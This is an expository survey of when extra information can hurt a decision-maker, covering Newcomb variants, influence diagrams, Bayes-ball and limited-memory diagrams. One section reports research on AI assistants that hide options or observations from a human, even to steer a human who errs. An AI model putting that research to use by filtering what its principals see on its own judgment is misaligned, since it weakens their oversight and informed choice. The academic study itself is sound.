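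Good's theorem holds for each farmer as long as the other's behaviour stays the same. An influence diagram for one farmer would include the neighbour's response as a chance node, with fixed probabilities given its parents. If the neighbour reacts to the farmer having the information, adding an information link to the farmer's decision without changing those probabilities would misdescribe the neighbour. Bargainers can use the same effect by deliberately staying ignorant. Thomas Schelling noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat has no force against someone who can't receive it.

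### Newcomb's problem with a glass box

Another group of counterexamples involves a predictor who has already acted on a forecast of what the decision-maker will do. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the choice can't affect what is already inside, and both boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by the outcome they would expect if they learned they had done it. They take one box, because people who do so usually find the million.

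Now suppose she can look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidentialist who looks will take both boxes, since that gets her $1,000 more whatever she sees. She knows this beforehand, so she regards looking as evidence that the predictor expected her to take both boxes and left the opaque one empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, her expected payoff is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 if she looks, and $900,000 if she takes one box without looking. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that she would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look.

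Schwarz shows where Good's proof fails for the evidentialist. The proof uses the same probabilities P(*x*) on both sides of the inequality, but she thinks the box is probably empty if she looks and probably full if she takes one box without looking. An influence diagram can't represent these beliefs, because a decision with no information links is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it, and an arrow from her choice to the prediction would mean that she causes it.

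Wells thinks evidential decision theory is irrational, but he doesn't think this game shows that, because evidentialists end up richer than causalists in it even after paying a small fee not to look. The predictor gives them better boxes. Wells therefore invented a game in which a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which is pointless because the box is the same either way. But a predictor has guessed whether she will pay for the box and has set a light accordingly. The light is on if the box contains the check and he expected her to take it for free, and off if it contains the invoice and he expected her to pay. In the other two cases he set the light by tossing another coin. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

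Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and the evidentialist pays for the box, the predictor must have expected her to pay, and in that case the light is on only if the box contains the check. She would make $3,000 for certain. If she takes the box for free, the check is only twice as likely as the invoice, and she expects to make about $2,667. If the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by paying and $4,000 by taking the box for free. So once she has looked, she pays for the box either way. Before looking, however, she expects to lose $2,000 on average by paying for the box and to earn $1,000 by taking it for free. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. The causalist looks, takes the box for free and earns $1,000 on average.

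One objection is that the evidentialist would do just as well as the causalist if she could commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that causalists can't commit either and still don't lose money. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, which defends evidential decision theory, denies that Wells has described any single problem in which evidentialists do worse. It argues that his example could be any of four problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. Both sides agree that a player who can choose a whole policy in advance loses nothing by looking. They disagree about whether a theory should be judged by the results of players who can't.

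Causal decision theory can also recommend refusing free evidence. In one of Schwarz's cases, a causalist can check whether it is raining before she picks a black or a white box. A predictor put $1 in the black box if he expected her to check and $2 in the white box if he didn't, and she thinks the two equally likely. If she doesn't check, she will take the white box, which is worth $1 to her on average. If she checks, she will become confident that he expected it and take the black box, which by her present estimate is worth only $0.50. So she doesn't check. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells also concedes, citing a 1990 result by Patrick Maher, that causal decision theory sometimes violates Good's theorem.

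Wells objects that an evidentialist can choose what her own theory will require of her. He describes two boxes, one with $100 in it, and a red and a green switch that a predictor has set to be correlated with the money and with the predictor's own prediction. An evidentialist who looks at the red switch will take box A, whether the switch is on or off. If she looks at the green switch, she will take box B, whatever she sees. She knows all this beforehand, and evidential decision theory permits her to look at either one. Looking doesn't make her worse off here, since every option is worth $50 to her at the start, so Good's theorem still holds. But it is odd that she can make either box the only rational choice when a fair coin decided where the money went.

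### An unmarked clock

Ahmed and Salow's own first counterexample has no predictor, and the decision-maker maximizes ordinary expected utility. She glances at a clock with no markings and one hand, which points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. She can tell the direction only to within one place, so if the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two bets are available, one on an odd number and one on an even number. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins.

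Without looking, she thinks odd and even are equally likely, so she declines both bets. If she looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining directions are even, so she buys the bet on an even number and loses 60 cents. If the hand is at an even number, she buys the bet on an odd one. So if she looks, she will lose wherever the hand points, and she can work this out beforehand.

The premise that the possible answers are mutually exclusive fails, because "52, 53 or 54" and "53, 54 or 55" can both be true. Ahmed and Salow find it implausible that she could notice what she has learned and work out that the hand must be in the middle of the range, since a glance would then tell her the exact direction. Even if she is most confident in the middle direction, the problem remains for some price of the bets whenever she gives each neighbouring direction a probability above 0.25. Looking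 would help her if she gave the middle direction a probability of 0.8.

In an influence diagram, the clock would be a node X with 60 values, and one decision rule is to bet on odd when X is odd and on even otherwise. This rule earns 40 cents every time, so the graph version of the theorem holds. But the decision-maker can't follow the rule because she doesn't know which value X took. A link X → D therefore assumes that she can tell the values of X apart, and an imprecise reading of X has to be represented by a separate node.

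### Other probabilities and other preferences

The third premise fails for people who refuse to put a single number on their uncertainty. Suppose a decision-maker can't see how a fair coin landed and has no idea how likely a certain candidate is to win an election, so she allows any probability of a win from 0 to 1. A bet that wins 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails is worth 0.5 to her. A well-informed friend offers to tell her whether the two events "match", meaning heads and a win or tails and a loss. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability that the candidate wins, and if they don't, it becomes the probability that the candidate loses. Either could be anything from 0 to 1. If she judges bets by their worst case, she will turn the bet down whatever her friend says, so she would pay up to 0.5 not to hear the answer.

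Good raised this kind of problem himself in 1974 and credited it to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld. It arises because the decision-maker judges the worst case again after hearing the news. The rule "take the bet whatever the friend says" is worth 0.5 under every probability she allows, so the news couldn't hurt her if she committed to a rule beforehand. Ahmed and Salow note that some other decision rules for imprecise probabilities may preserve a weak form of the theorem.

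Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that precise probabilities can cause the same trouble if they are only finitely additive. The usual axioms require the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events to add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Some statisticians drop this requirement, which lets them describe picking a whole number at random, with each number having probability zero. Suppose two numbers, M and N, are picked this way, and each is equally likely to be the larger. A decision-maker is offered a bet that wins 0.2 if M is larger and loses 0.8 otherwise. The bet is worth −0.3 to her, so she declines it. But whatever value of N she sees, she becomes certain that M is larger, because the finitely many numbers up to N have total probability zero, and she takes the bet. She would therefore pay up to 0.3 not to see N.

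Good's proof fails here because her expectation before looking doesn't equal the average of her expectations after looking. The two are always equal in a compatible model, because each node has finitely many values.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended risk-weighted expected utility, a theory in which rational people may weigh risk differently than they would under expected utility. A person values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*². Suppose her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.5, and a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100 at random. The safe ticket always pays $1 million. The risky ticket pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. The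 safe ticket is worth 1 to her and the risky one is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 0.5 ≈ 0.985, so she picks the safe ticket.

If she first learns whether the number is above 11, she will change her mind. Above 11 the tickets pay the same. At 11 or below, the risky ticket wins $5 million with probability 10/11 and is worth (10/11)² × 1.5 = 1.24, so she takes it. Looking therefore amounts to choosing the risky ticket, which she values at 0.985 before looking, and she would pay a little not to look. She also prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many people have both preferences. This combination is known as the Allais paradox, and no assignment of utilities makes it consistent with expected utility.

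Critics say she is open to exploitation, since a bookmaker could charge her to keep the information from her. Her defenders answer that she isn't wasting money, because she knew she would give up the safe ticket if she looked, so she could not have looked and kept it for free. Ahmed and Salow leave the question open. They compare her to a government that also cares about inequality between states, for which choosing the best regime for each state separately may not give the best national result.

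### A later self with other preferences

Someone can also expect to change her mind because her priorities will change. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti studied this in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000), for people who give extra weight to the present. Suppose a woman will decide next year whether to smoke. Smoking would give her a pleasure of 4 then and, if she is vulnerable, a harm of 10 later. She thinks she is 85% likely to be vulnerable, so the expected harm is 8.5. Today she weighs the pleasure and the harm equally because both are in the future, so she hopes she won't smoke. Next year the pleasure will be immediate, and she will count the later harm at half. If she still thinks she is 85% likely to be vulnerable, she will abstain, because half the expected harm is 4.25, which is more than 4.

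Some information can be worse for her than none, even when complete information is better. An imperfect test would put the probability of harm at either 70% or 100%, with equal chances. At 70% she will smoke, because she will count the expected harm of 7 as only 3.5, which is less than the gain of 4. By her present standards, smoking then has a net value of 4 − 7 = −3, so the test is worth −1.5 and she avoids it. A perfect test would show with probability 15% that she can smoke safely, for a gain of 4, and otherwise she would abstain, so it is worth 0.6.

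One can treat the two selves as two people with different utilities, so this is a case where other people react. If she could bind herself today to a rule for next year, such as smoking only if the test proved it safe, she would lose nothing by taking either test.

### Assistants that hide information

The farmers and the smoker do worse because interests conflict. Extra information should be safe when everyone wants the same thing. Bruno Bassan and colleagues proved in 2003 that more information makes no player worse off in equilibrium in a class of one-shot games that includes all games with a common payoff. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024) examines games in which players act over time and can affect what the other sees. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant share one utility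 function, but only the human knows what it is. In a partially observable assistance game, each may also see things that the other doesn't.

In one example, a human asks a computer for the available versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics processors. Only some versions work with the rest of her software. An assistant knows which ones work but can't tell her; it can only hide versions from the list. Its best option is to hide every version that won't work, so that she can pick any that remains. If only one of three versions works and she picks at random, she would succeed a third of the time with the full list and every time with the filtered one.

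Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the payoff but give the human a more informative observation, in Blackwell's sense. Hiding versions is interference by this definition, and they prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies includes interference. The human doesn't need to know that the assistant is hiding anything.

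They resolve this apparent counterexample to Good's theorem by judging the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions. If the human only knows that some versions are missing, she learns less from the filtered list than she would from the full one. But if she knows that the assistant hides exactly the versions that don't work, she can learn from the filtered list which ones do, and the full list doesn't contain this information. They prove that there is always an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this broader sense. Roughly, if its policy did interfere, the assistant could switch to a more informative one, and the human could garble what she sees and act as before. In the graph, the example is consistent with the theorem because showing the human the full list alongside the filtered one would add a link, which could never hurt, while showing the full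 list instead removes the link through which the assistant's knowledge reached her.

If the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, it never needs to interfere with what she observes. Suppose it installs software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. Running an experiment afterwards earns 1 if the installation succeeded and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, the human doesn't run the experiment and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation succeeded and gets 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures. The assistant also never needs to interfere if it can send the human unlimited messages, though Emmons and colleagues expect that in practice messages take effort to read and people sometimes misunderstand them.

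Their other two reasons for interference depend on a human who doesn't play optimally. In the first, she always picks the option she likes best at the moment and never uses her choices to signal. An assistant that wants to learn whether she prefers machines built for graphics processors or for ordinary ones may make a choice between two ordinary machines look like a choice between the two kinds, to see which she picks. In the second, she makes mistakes, more often when the options are close. Suppose one of two settings for a command is better, by either 1 or 7 units of utility with equal probability. A short summary tells her which is better, and the full manual also tells her by how much. In the standard model of such mistakes, she picks an option with probability proportional to *e* raised to its expected utility. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 more than the other on average,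 so she picks it 98% of the time and her expected gain over the worse setting is 3.93. With the manual, her expected gain is only 3.86, because she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1.

They also simulated a game in which the human chooses among five products, each with one quality that she sees and another that only the assistant may see. The assistant can hide products from her. When it had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average payoff. The best number to hide rose with how much the assistant knew, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wastes what the human knew about it. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which made the choice for her.

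## Finding the observations that one decision needs, 1984 to 1998

Influence diagrams of real decisions tend to have more information links than the decision needs, because they include what the decision-maker sees before she chooses, whether or not it can help her. Between 1984 and 1998, decision analysts worked out how to find the unnecessary links from the arrows alone, without estimating any probabilities.

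When Howard and Matheson published their paper on influence diagrams in 1984, analysts still had to turn a diagram into a decision tree to solve it. Two years later, Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* gave an algorithm that works on the diagram itself and shrinks it until only the utility is left. For a diagram with one utility node it needs four operations:

- Delete any chance node or decision that has no outgoing arrows. Shachter calls such a node barren.
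- If a chance node's only outgoing arrow goes to the utility, average over its values. The utility then takes over the node's parents.
- If a chance node also has arrows to other chance nodes, reverse those arrows first, using Bayes' rule. The two nodes at the ends of a reversed arrow inherit each other's parents.
- If a decision's only outgoing arrow goes to the utility, and the decision-maker sees all the utility's other parents, choose the best option for each combination of their values, and put this rule in place of the decision.

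The company earns 100 if it launches its product in a good market and loses 60 in a bad one. The market, S, affects the result of a survey, X₁, and a manager who has read the survey writes a memo about it, X₂. The board reads both before deciding. The arrows are S → U, D → U and S → X₁ → X₂, with information links from X₁ and X₂ to D. After the analyst reverses S → X₁, the only arrow out of S goes to U, so she can average over S. The parents of U are now D and X₁, so the best choice depends on X₁ alone. Once a rule based on X₁ replaces D, the memo has no outgoing arrows and she can delete it. None of these steps requires numbers, so she knows that the memo is useless before anyone estimates how accurate the manager is.

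Smith (1989), in *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling*, made Howard and Matheson's results rigorous by treating a diagram as a set of statements about conditional independence.

### The test for one decision

With d-separation, an analyst can skip the reductions and test each observation directly. Let O be the set of observations with links to D, and let U_D be the utilities downstream of D. An observation X in O is non-requisite if

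$$X \perp U_D \mid \{D\} \cup (O \setminus \{X\}),$$

where ⊥ stands for d-separation in the graph. In words, D and the other observations together block every path from X to the utilities that D can affect. Otherwise X is requisite. The test returns "worthless" for the non-requisite observations and "not ruled out" for the requisite ones.

Only the utilities downstream of D matter when working out which observations D needs. If the traveller hates rain whatever activity she has booked, and the diagram has a separate utility node for this, the forecast helps her predict that part of her satisfaction. But her decision can't change it, so that node gives her no reason to read the forecast.

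In the launch problem, one path from the memo to the profit is X₂ ← X₁ ← S → U. The board has seen the survey, X₁, which is in the middle of a chain on this path and so blocks it. D blocks X₂ → D → U in the same way. On the path X₂ → D ← X₁ ← S → U, D is a collider that the test treats as known, so D does not block the path, but X₁ does. Any path that enters D through one information link and leaves through another passes through another observation of D, which blocks it. In a graph with one decision, the test can therefore ignore the information links.

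The memo is non-requisite only because the board sees the survey. If the survey is right 80% of the time and the memo reports its result correctly 90% of the time, the memo matches the market with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. By the formula for the value of a survey, a board that sees only the memo gains 80 × 0.74 − 50 = 9.2. If the board sees the survey, it gains 14 and the memo adds nothing.

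An extra observation can also make another one useful. Suppose the survey is wrong one time in five because a clerk sometimes swaps the codes for "yes" and "no", and the board can find out whether this happened (N). The arrows are now S → U, D → U and S → X₁ ← N, with links from X₁ and N to D. Without the survey, N is non-requisite because the unobserved collider X₁ blocks the path N → X₁ ← S → U. A board that knows only that the clerk swapped the codes learns nothing about the market. Observing the survey opens the collider, and N becomes requisite. A board with both can reverse the result whenever the codes were swapped, so it always knows the state of the market. That is worth 30, so N is worth 16 to a board with the survey and 0 to a board without it.

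Shachter's *Bayes-Ball* (1998) has a similar example. A decision-maker has to act on an unknown state of the world, and she can see historical data, the result of a new experiment and the design of that experiment. All three are requisite. The design has no bearing on the state, but she needs it to interpret the result, just as the board needs N. If she can see the state itself, that is the only requisite observation.

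### Why the test is sound

The argument about the lottery where a friend whispers a lucky number extends to any graph with one decision. Let X be a non-requisite observation of D, let *z* be the values of all the other observations of D, and let *u* be the sum of the utilities downstream of D.

1. The choice at D can't affect a utility that isn't downstream of it. Such utilities have the same expected value under every rule, so the best rule is the one with the highest expected *u*.

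2. The observations aren't downstream of D either, so the probabilities P(*x*, *z*) are the same under every rule. A rule π therefore earns

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] = \sum_{x,z} P(x,z) \sum_d \pi(d \mid x,z)\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid d,x,z].$$

3. D-separation implies independence in every compatible model. (To apply this, treat D as a chance node that gives each option some probability. The expectations given *d*, *x* and *z* don't depend on which probabilities.) So E[*u* | *d*, *x*, *z*] equals E[*u* | *d*, *z*], which we can call *g*(*d*, *z*).

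4. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] = \sum_z P(z) \sum_x P(x \mid z) \sum_d \pi(d \mid x,z)\, g(d,z) \;\le\; \sum_z P(z) \max_d g(d,z),$$

because for each *z* the inner sums are a weighted average of the numbers *g*(*d*, *z*).

5. A rule that looks only at *z* and picks the option with the highest *g*(*d*, *z*) earns the right-hand side. No rule that uses X can do better, so the value of information of X is zero.

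None of these steps uses the actual probabilities or payoffs, so the test is sound. Researchers took about two more decades to settle whether it is also complete.

The proof covers the removal of one observation, but an analyst can remove all the non-requisite observations of a decision at once. The same shortcut can fail when observations are judged by their calculated value. Someone who sees a coin both directly and in a mirror loses nothing by giving up either view, but does lose by giving up both. This can't happen with the graph test. If it could, an active path would still run from a downstream utility to one of the removed observations. The part of that path from the utility to the first removed observation on it would also have been active with all the links in place, so that observation would have been requisite. With several decisions, removing a link at one decision can change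 the result at another, so the analyst has to repeat the test.

### Bayes-ball

The number of paths between two nodes can grow exponentially with the size of a graph, so checking them one by one can be impractical. Shachter's Bayes-ball algorithm classifies all the observations of a decision in one run. It sends an imaginary ball along the arrows in either direction. What happens at each node depends on the node's type and on whether the ball came from a parent or a child (a node at the head of an outgoing arrow).

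| Type of node | Ball comes from a child | Ball comes from a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved chance node | Goes to all parents and all children | Goes to all children |
| Observed node | Stops | Bounces back to all parents |
| Unobserved node that its parents determine exactly | Goes to all parents | Goes to all children |

The first two rows are the rules of d-separation, although the table has no separate rule for an unobserved collider with an observed descendant, such as the sneeze when only the tissues are observed. In that case, the ball passes through the collider, bounces off the descendant, returns to the collider from below and goes on to all the collider's parents.

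To find which observations D needs, the analyst treats D and all of O as observed, ignores the information links, and starts the ball at each utility downstream of D as if it had come from a child. The requisite observations are those the ball reaches. If the ball never reaches D, the decision makes no difference to the payoff.

On the graph with the swapped codes, the ball moves as follows:

1. It starts at U and goes to the parents of U, which are S and D.
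2. At D it stops, because D is observed and the ball came from a child.
3. S is unobserved and the ball came from a child, so it goes to all the children of S, which are U and X₁. U has no children, so nothing more happens there.
4. X₁ is observed and the ball came from a parent, so it bounces back to both parents, S and N.
5. At N it stops. S has already sent the ball everywhere it can go, so the run is over.

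The ball has reached X₁ and N, so both are requisite. On the graph with the memo, it reaches X₁ the same way, but X₁'s only parent is S, so the ball bounces back there and never reaches X₂.

The run also shows which probabilities the analyst needs to find the best rule. They are those of the nodes that sent the ball to their parents, or would have if they had any. With the memo, these nodes are U, S and X₁, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate how reliable the manager is. With the swapped codes, they are again U, S and X₁. The probability of N isn't needed because the board will know whether the clerk swapped the codes and can choose well without knowing how often this happens. The board would need that frequency to work out beforehand how much knowing N is worth.

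One run is enough for all the observations because, as Shachter points out, whether the ball reaches a node depends only on the nodes along the way, not on whether that node itself is observed. So the ball reaches an observation exactly when that observation could still change beliefs about the utility given all the other observations, which is the condition in the test.

The algorithm marks the top of a node when it sends the ball to the node's parents and the bottom when it sends the ball to the children, and it never does either twice. The marks keep the ball from bouncing between S and X₁ forever. The ball crosses each arrow at most once in each direction, so it makes at most twice as many moves as there are arrows. Setting up the marks and reading off the results takes one more step per node. The running time is therefore at worst linear in the size of the graph, and it is shorter if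 the ball reaches only a small part of the graph.

The last row of the table covers nodes that are exact functions of their parents. Suppose a manager sees the sales of each of her two shops, and the profit from her decision depends on total sales. An accountant has also given her an estimate of the total. Plain d-separation classifies the estimate as requisite, because the total is an unobserved common cause of the estimate and the profit. But the manager already knows the total, because it is the exact sum of two numbers she has seen. The ball therefore goes from the profit to the total and on to the two shops, but never down to the estimate. Knowing which nodes are exact functions rules out some of the compatible models, so more of the observations can be recognized as worthless.

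When Shachter published his algorithm, it was already in use in programs including Microsoft's software for probabilistic networks. In his paper, he claimed to correct an error in an earlier algorithm by Geiger and colleagues. He later added a note withdrawing the claim and admitting that he had not examined their paper while writing his own.

For a sequence of decisions, he gave a version that starts with the last decision and works backwards, keeping its marks from one decision to the next, so it handles them all in linear time. In Shachter (2013), *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, first published a year later, in 1999, he explains that this version assumes that each decision affects every utility that later decisions affect. When this is false, it can keep observations that a decision doesn't need. A more accurate version runs the ball from scratch for each decision, so its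 running time is proportional to the number of decisions times the size of the graph.

One example in that paper has three decisions. By the last decision, the decision-maker has seen five variables, but only one of them is requisite. If that variable and the decision each have two possible values, only four deterministic rules need comparing.

Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998), in *A Note about Redundancy in Influence Diagrams*, also warned about redundant arrows, showing that they can make the time needed to solve a diagram grow exponentially and aren't always easy to spot. They gave a graphical criterion for finding and removing the redundant parts of a diagram. The smaller diagram gives the same optimal policy, and its remaining arrows show exactly what is relevant to know at each decision.

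### Ranking observations by their position

The test sorts observations into two groups, but a company with a limited budget also wants to know which of the useful ones to buy. Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, first published in 1996, found that the graph can sometimes be used to compare their value. If neither of two chance nodes X and Y is downstream of D, and X d-separates Y from U, then X is worth at least as much as Y in every compatible model.

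There is a short argument for this using the test. Seeing both X and Y is at least as good as seeing Y alone, because the decision-maker can ignore X. It is no better than seeing X alone, because Y is non-requisite once she has X. So X alone is at least as good as Y alone. Poh and Horvitz prove it with algebra. Since Y says nothing about U beyond what X says, someone who sees *y* estimates the payoff of *d* by averaging over the possible values of X, and

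$$\sum_y P(y) \max_d \sum_x P(x \mid y)\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid x,d] \;\le\; \sum_y P(y) \sum_x P(x \mid y) \max_d \mathbb{E}[U \mid x,d].$$

The left side is her expected payoff if she sees Y, and the right side is her expected payoff if she sees X. The inequality is Good's theorem, applied separately for each *y*. Poh and Horvitz measure value by the highest price she would pay, and the result holds for anyone who prefers more money to less, including people who dislike risk.

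In the launch problem, the market d-separates the survey from the profit, and the survey d-separates the memo from the profit. Learning the market is worth 30, the survey 14 and the memo 9.2. The order of these values follows from the arrows, so calculating one value also sets limits on the others. An analyst who knows that the survey is worth 14 can refuse to pay more than that for anything based solely on it.

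In a chain like this, an observation's value falls or stays the same with distance from the utility. In other graphs, distance is not a reliable guide. If the profit also depends slightly on the price of packaging, that price has an arrow straight to U and the survey doesn't, but the survey may well be worth more. Neither one d-separates the other from the profit, so the graph doesn't determine which is worth more.

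To rank observations, Poh and Horvitz check pairs of chance nodes joined by an arrow or with only a decision between them. When one node d-separates the other from the utility, they draw a new arrow towards the more valuable one. Following these new arrows gives further rankings. In their example with seven chance nodes, this method ranks four of the 21 pairs directly and two more by following the arrows. The analyst has to rank the other 15 by calculation.

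The ranking also requires that neither variable is downstream of the decision, which rules out the encephalitis patient's recovery. Howard had suggested a way round this in 1990, which he called canonical form. The analyst adds a chance node for how the patient would respond to each possible treatment, and this node and her choice then fully determine her recovery. The new node isn't downstream of her choice, so the analyst can ask what she would pay to know its value and rank it against other observations.

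Costs can change which observation the company should prefer. If the more valuable observation costs no more than the other, the company should prefer it. But suppose the survey costs 10 and the memo is free. The survey is worth 14 before costs and the memo 9.2, but the survey's net value is only 4, so the company should prefer the memo.

The ranking of single observations also does not show what they are worth together. A company that bought the most valuable ones first would leave the news about the swapped codes until last, although a board that already has the survey gains more from the news than it gained from the survey. Poh and Horvitz extend their theorem to sets of observations. The market d-separates the pair of the survey and the news from the profit, so the pair is worth at most as much as knowing the market. In this case, both are worth 30.

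## Several decisions and limited memory, 1999 to 2001

The launch problem has only one decision. For problems with several in a row, most work on influence diagrams before 1999 assumed that at each decision the decision-maker can use everything she saw and did earlier. This assumption, called no-forgetting, suits a single careful person, but it makes the last decisions of a long sequence very hard to compute.

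*Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) gives the example of a pig breeder. A pig has a disease in the first month with probability 10%. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and the breeder decides whether to inject it for 100 kroner. The test is positive for 80% of sick pigs and 10% of healthy ones. Without an injection, a healthy pig falls ill by the next month with probability 20%, and a sick one stays ill with probability 90%. An injection lowers these probabilities to 10% and 50%. In the fourth month the breeder sells the pig for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is sick.

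By the third month a breeder with full records has seen three test results and made two decisions about injections. These five yes/no variables give 32 possible histories, so there are 2³² deterministic rules for the third decision alone. With monthly decisions for a year, the last decision would depend on 23 such variables, which give about 8.4 million possible histories.

### Drawing memory as links

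Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped the assumption that the decision-maker remembers every earlier decision and observation. In a limited-memory influence diagram, the decision-maker knows at each decision only the variables with a link to it. The analyst can still represent full memory by drawing a link to each decision from every earlier decision and everything observed there, and can represent forgetting by leaving some of these links out. The same diagrams can describe several people who work towards one goal but can't tell each other everything.

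If the breeder keeps no records and sees only the current month's test, each decision has four deterministic rules: always inject, never inject, inject after a positive test, or inject after a negative one. The three decisions together have 4³ = 64 policies, regardless of the number of possible histories.

Lauritzen and Nilsson look for a good set of decision rules with a method they call single policy updating, where a "policy" is the rule for one decision. The method starts with any set of rules and replaces the rule for one decision with the best one given all the others. It does this for each decision in turn and stops when a full round brings no improvement. In the pig example, they start with a breeder who decides by tossing a coin, and they update the rule for the last month first.

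| Decision updated | New rule | Expected payoff in kroner |
|---|---|---|
| None | Toss a coin every month | 644 |
| Third month | Inject after a positive test | 667 |
| Second month | Inject after a positive test | 690 |
| First month | Never inject | 727 |

The next round changes nothing. Lauritzen and Nilsson confirmed that 727 is the best that any of the 64 policies can achieve.

With full records the breeder can get 729 kroner per pig, so the records are worth about 2 kroner. She leaves the pig alone in the first month, injects it in the second if both tests so far were positive, and injects it in the third if the third test is positive or the first two were. A breeder with no tests would do best to inject every pig in the third month only, which would get her 721 kroner. The tests are therefore worth only about 6 kroner per pig to a breeder without records.

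### When updating gets stuck

No update can lower the expected payoff, and there are finitely many deterministic rules, so the method always stops. But it may stop at a policy that could be improved only by changing more than one rule at once. Suppose two managers of the company separately choose to work towards a spring or an autumn launch. The company earns 3 if both choose autumn and 2 if both choose spring. It earns 1.5 if only the first manager chooses autumn, and nothing if only the second does.

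Suppose both managers start by tossing coins, and the second one's choice is updated first. Spring earns the company (2 + 1.5)/2 = 1.75 on average and autumn earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so she switches to spring. The first manager then also does better with spring, which earns 2 instead of 1.5. Neither can now improve the result alone, so the company stays at 2 when it could earn 3. Updating the first manager first would have led to 3, but in general an analyst can't know beforehand which order will work.

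If the second manager can see what the first one chose, the problem disappears. Her best rule is to choose the same season, since this earns 2 instead of 0 if he chose spring and 3 instead of 1.5 if he chose autumn. The rule is best however he makes his choice. Once she adopts it, he chooses autumn and the company earns 3.

### Solubility

A graph is soluble if the analyst can always solve it this way, one decision at a time from last to first. van Merwijk and colleagues define this with extra nodes. For each decision Dᵢ, add a chance node Πᵢ with a single arrow to Dᵢ, which stands for the rule that the decision-maker follows there. Let Oᵢ be the observations of Dᵢ. The graph is soluble if the decisions can be put in an order D₁, …, Dₙ such that, for every *i*,

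$$\{\Pi_1,\dots,\Pi_{i-1}\} \perp U_{D_i} \mid \{D_i\} \cup O_i.$$

In words, once a decision-maker knows what she has observed at Dᵢ and what she chooses there, finding out which rules the earlier decisions followed gives her no more information about the utilities she can affect. Each option at Dᵢ then has the same expected utility whatever the earlier rules were, so one rule at Dᵢ is best in every case.

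The managers' first graph has only the arrows D₁ → U and D₂ → U. The path Π₁ → D₁ → U is active given D₂, so the second manager's best choice depends on the first one's rule. Reversing the order doesn't help, because Π₂ → D₂ → U is active given D₁. Adding the link D₁ → D₂ lets the second manager observe D₁, which blocks the path from Π₁. The graph of the breeder without records is not soluble, because an injection she has forgotten still affects the pig's health, so Lauritzen and Nilsson had to check the result against the other policies.

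Every diagram with no-forgetting is soluble. A path from Π₁ must enter D₁ first. If it leaves D₁ along an outgoing arrow, D₁ blocks it, because D₁ is observed at later decisions. If it leaves against an incoming arrow, D₁ is a collider, and the next node is one observed at D₁. That node blocks the path because it is also observed at later decisions.

In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, a conference paper from 2000, Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013) show that single policy updating needs only one round in a soluble graph. The method starts with rules that give every option the same probability. It finds the best rule for the last decision and turns that decision into a chance node that follows this rule. It then repeats this step for each earlier decision, working back to the first.

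The random start matters because the second manager has to respond well to both seasons if the first manager chooses each with some probability. If his initial rule were always to choose spring, she would lose nothing with a rule that responds to autumn with spring. When his turn came, he would find that autumn earns only 1.5 and stay with spring. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that a 1994 paper by Zhang and colleagues overlooked this problem.

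### Removing one link can make another useless

The test for requisite observations also works with several decisions, but one pass over them in the wrong order can miss useless links. Suppose the first manager reads some gossip, Y, before making his choice, D₁. The second manager hears a distorted version of the gossip, X, and sees his choice before making her own, D₂. The company's profit, U, depends directly only on the two choices, so the arrows are Y → D₁, Y → X, X → D₂, D₁ → D₂, D₁ → U and D₂ → U.

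The second manager never learns Y, so no-forgetting fails, but the graph is still soluble. The only path from Π₁ to U that D₁ does not block is Π₁ → D₁ ← Y → X → D₂ → U, and X blocks it because she has observed X.

If the analyst starts with the first manager, Y looks requisite. Given D₁, the path Y → X → D₂ → U is active because he knows neither X nor D₂. Letting him see Y can raise the company's average earnings if the second manager behaves foolishly. Suppose the gossip is equally likely to favour either season, X always matches it, and she always follows it. If he reads it too, he can match her choice and the company earns 2.5 on average. If he can't read it, he does best by always choosing autumn, which earns 2.25 on average.

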